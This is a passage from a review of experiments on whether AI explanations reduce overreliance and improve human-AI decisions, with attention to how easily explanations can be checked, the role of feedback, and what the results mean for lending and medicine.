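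Fok lists 29 results from earlier experiments. In all five where the explanation let people check the AI's advice, people and the AI together did better than either alone. The same happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three, advice with a confidence score but no explanation also produced that improvement. The pattern is striking, but Fok classified the experiments after their results were known. The evidence would be more convincing if someone judged how easy each explanation was to check before running the experiments.

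*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations make people less likely to accept an AI's wrong answers. It reports five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. The researchers argued that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the effort of working it out themselves and the risk of accepting it unchecked. Explanations did not reduce over-reliance on the AI when the mazes were easy, but they did when the mazes were harder and checking a path saved more work. Explanations that were easier to read reduced over-reliance more. People also relied less on wrong answers when they could earn more by being right.

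The effort of checking an explanation may account for some earlier failures. In one experiment, people estimated the nutritional content of meals from photographs, and the AI explained its answer by listing the ingredients. Checking the list took about as much work as making one's own estimate, so people had little reason to do it. The effect of rewards suggests that people with more at stake, such as doctors, might check explanations more carefully than people in an online experiment. But doctors also have less time, so it is even more important that they can check an explanation quickly.

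Whether people can check an explanation also helps to explain why Haag found no significant difference between types of explanation. A heatmap and a ranked list of reasons why someone might not repay a loan are both feature attributions, but they differ in how easily people can check them. An inspector can look for a fault in the marked part of a circuit board, while a loan officer can't confirm a future default by looking at a debt ratio.

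Fok also concludes that faithfulness hardly matters for a single decision. If an AI finds a path through a maze by one method and draws it by another, the drawing is just as useful. This is right when the person only needs to know whether the answer is correct. But an applicant refused by a bank may want to know whether it held her age against her. An unfaithful explanation would be useless for that, even if the bank's prediction were easy to check.

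### Learning from feedback

People might also need practice before an explanation can help them. After enough cases, a loan officer could notice that a program tends to be wrong when it relies on a short credit history, but only if someone tells her which of its recommendations were mistakes.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, reexamined the 74 papers in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis. The typical experiment had one session with 30 cases, no practice, and no feedback about the right answers. Only ten of the papers included feedback. When people received explanations without feedback, they and the AI together did worse than whichever performed better alone (−0.31). When people received both explanations and feedback, the pair tended to do better than either alone (0.30). Feedback made no clear difference for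 people who saw no explanations.

Pairing explanations with feedback is promising but far from proven. The estimate for explanations with feedback rests on 24 results, and its plausible range runs from −0.18 to 0.48, so the true effect could be zero or negative. No experiment in the collection varied whether people received feedback, and those that provided it may have differed from the others in other ways. Marusich and colleagues told every participant after each decision whether it was right, and their explanations still did not improve accuracy. Twenty cases may have been too few to learn from, or the explanations may have contained nothing that distinguished the AI's good predictions from its bad ones.

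Feedback is also much harder to give in some jobs than in an experiment. A factory can test a circuit board the same day, but a bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower will default, and it never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Berger and colleagues expect feedback to help less when it is late or unreliable, so lending is a poor place to rely on it.

### What this means for credit and medicine

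These results are a weak test of sector-specific explanations because most participants were lay people doing tasks that researchers had invented. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 had novice participants and seven used a simulated AI. Designers can't build an explanation around a professional vocabulary or purpose when the participant is, for example, a person paid to guess strangers' incomes from census data.

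The small average effect therefore does not show that such explanations fail, but a bank or hospital cannot assume that they work. Fok's list of failures includes experiments on lending and sepsis in which the explanations ranked the factors behind the AI's advice. Senoner and colleagues' factory experiment is the strongest evidence in favour, because it tested a particular explanation on the people who would use it, doing a copy of their real task. However, it covers only one factory and one kind of explanation.

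Designers should begin with what a user can check. A doctor can check a fact that an AI has extracted from a patient's record if she can see where it came from. An explanation cannot let a loan officer verify a prediction about whether an applicant will repay, but it can help her verify the facts behind the prediction. If the program's main reason is a debt ratio of 40%, she can compare that figure with the applicant's payslips and loan statements. The explanation would then improve her decisions by exposing wrong data, even if it did not help her judge who will repay.

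These experiments are even weaker evidence about whether explanations help the applicant. Participants were in the position of the loan officer, who decides whether to follow a program's advice. The applicant has to decide whether to challenge the refusal and what to change before she applies again. A counterfactual may help her a great deal with the second decision even if it is useless to the officer, so Haag's result of −0.02 is not evidence against giving her one. Haag also excluded experiments in which people received explanations only after completing a task, which is when an applicant receives hers. A bank could run a more relevant test by randomly varying the kind of refusal letter it sends, then counting how many applicants in each group found a mistake in their records or qualified for a loan the next time.
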